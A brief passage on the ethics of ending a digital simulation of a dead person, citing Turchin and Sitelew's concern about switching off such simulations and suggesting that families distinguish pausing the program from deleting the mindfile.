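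Ending the representation may be painful. Turchin and Sitelew worry that switching off a simulation of a dead person repeats the death, and they think this happened with Mazurenko's. The page should therefore distinguish switching the program off from deleting the mindfile. If her son and her sister disagree, they can switch the program off and seal the files, so that either of them can still change their mind.
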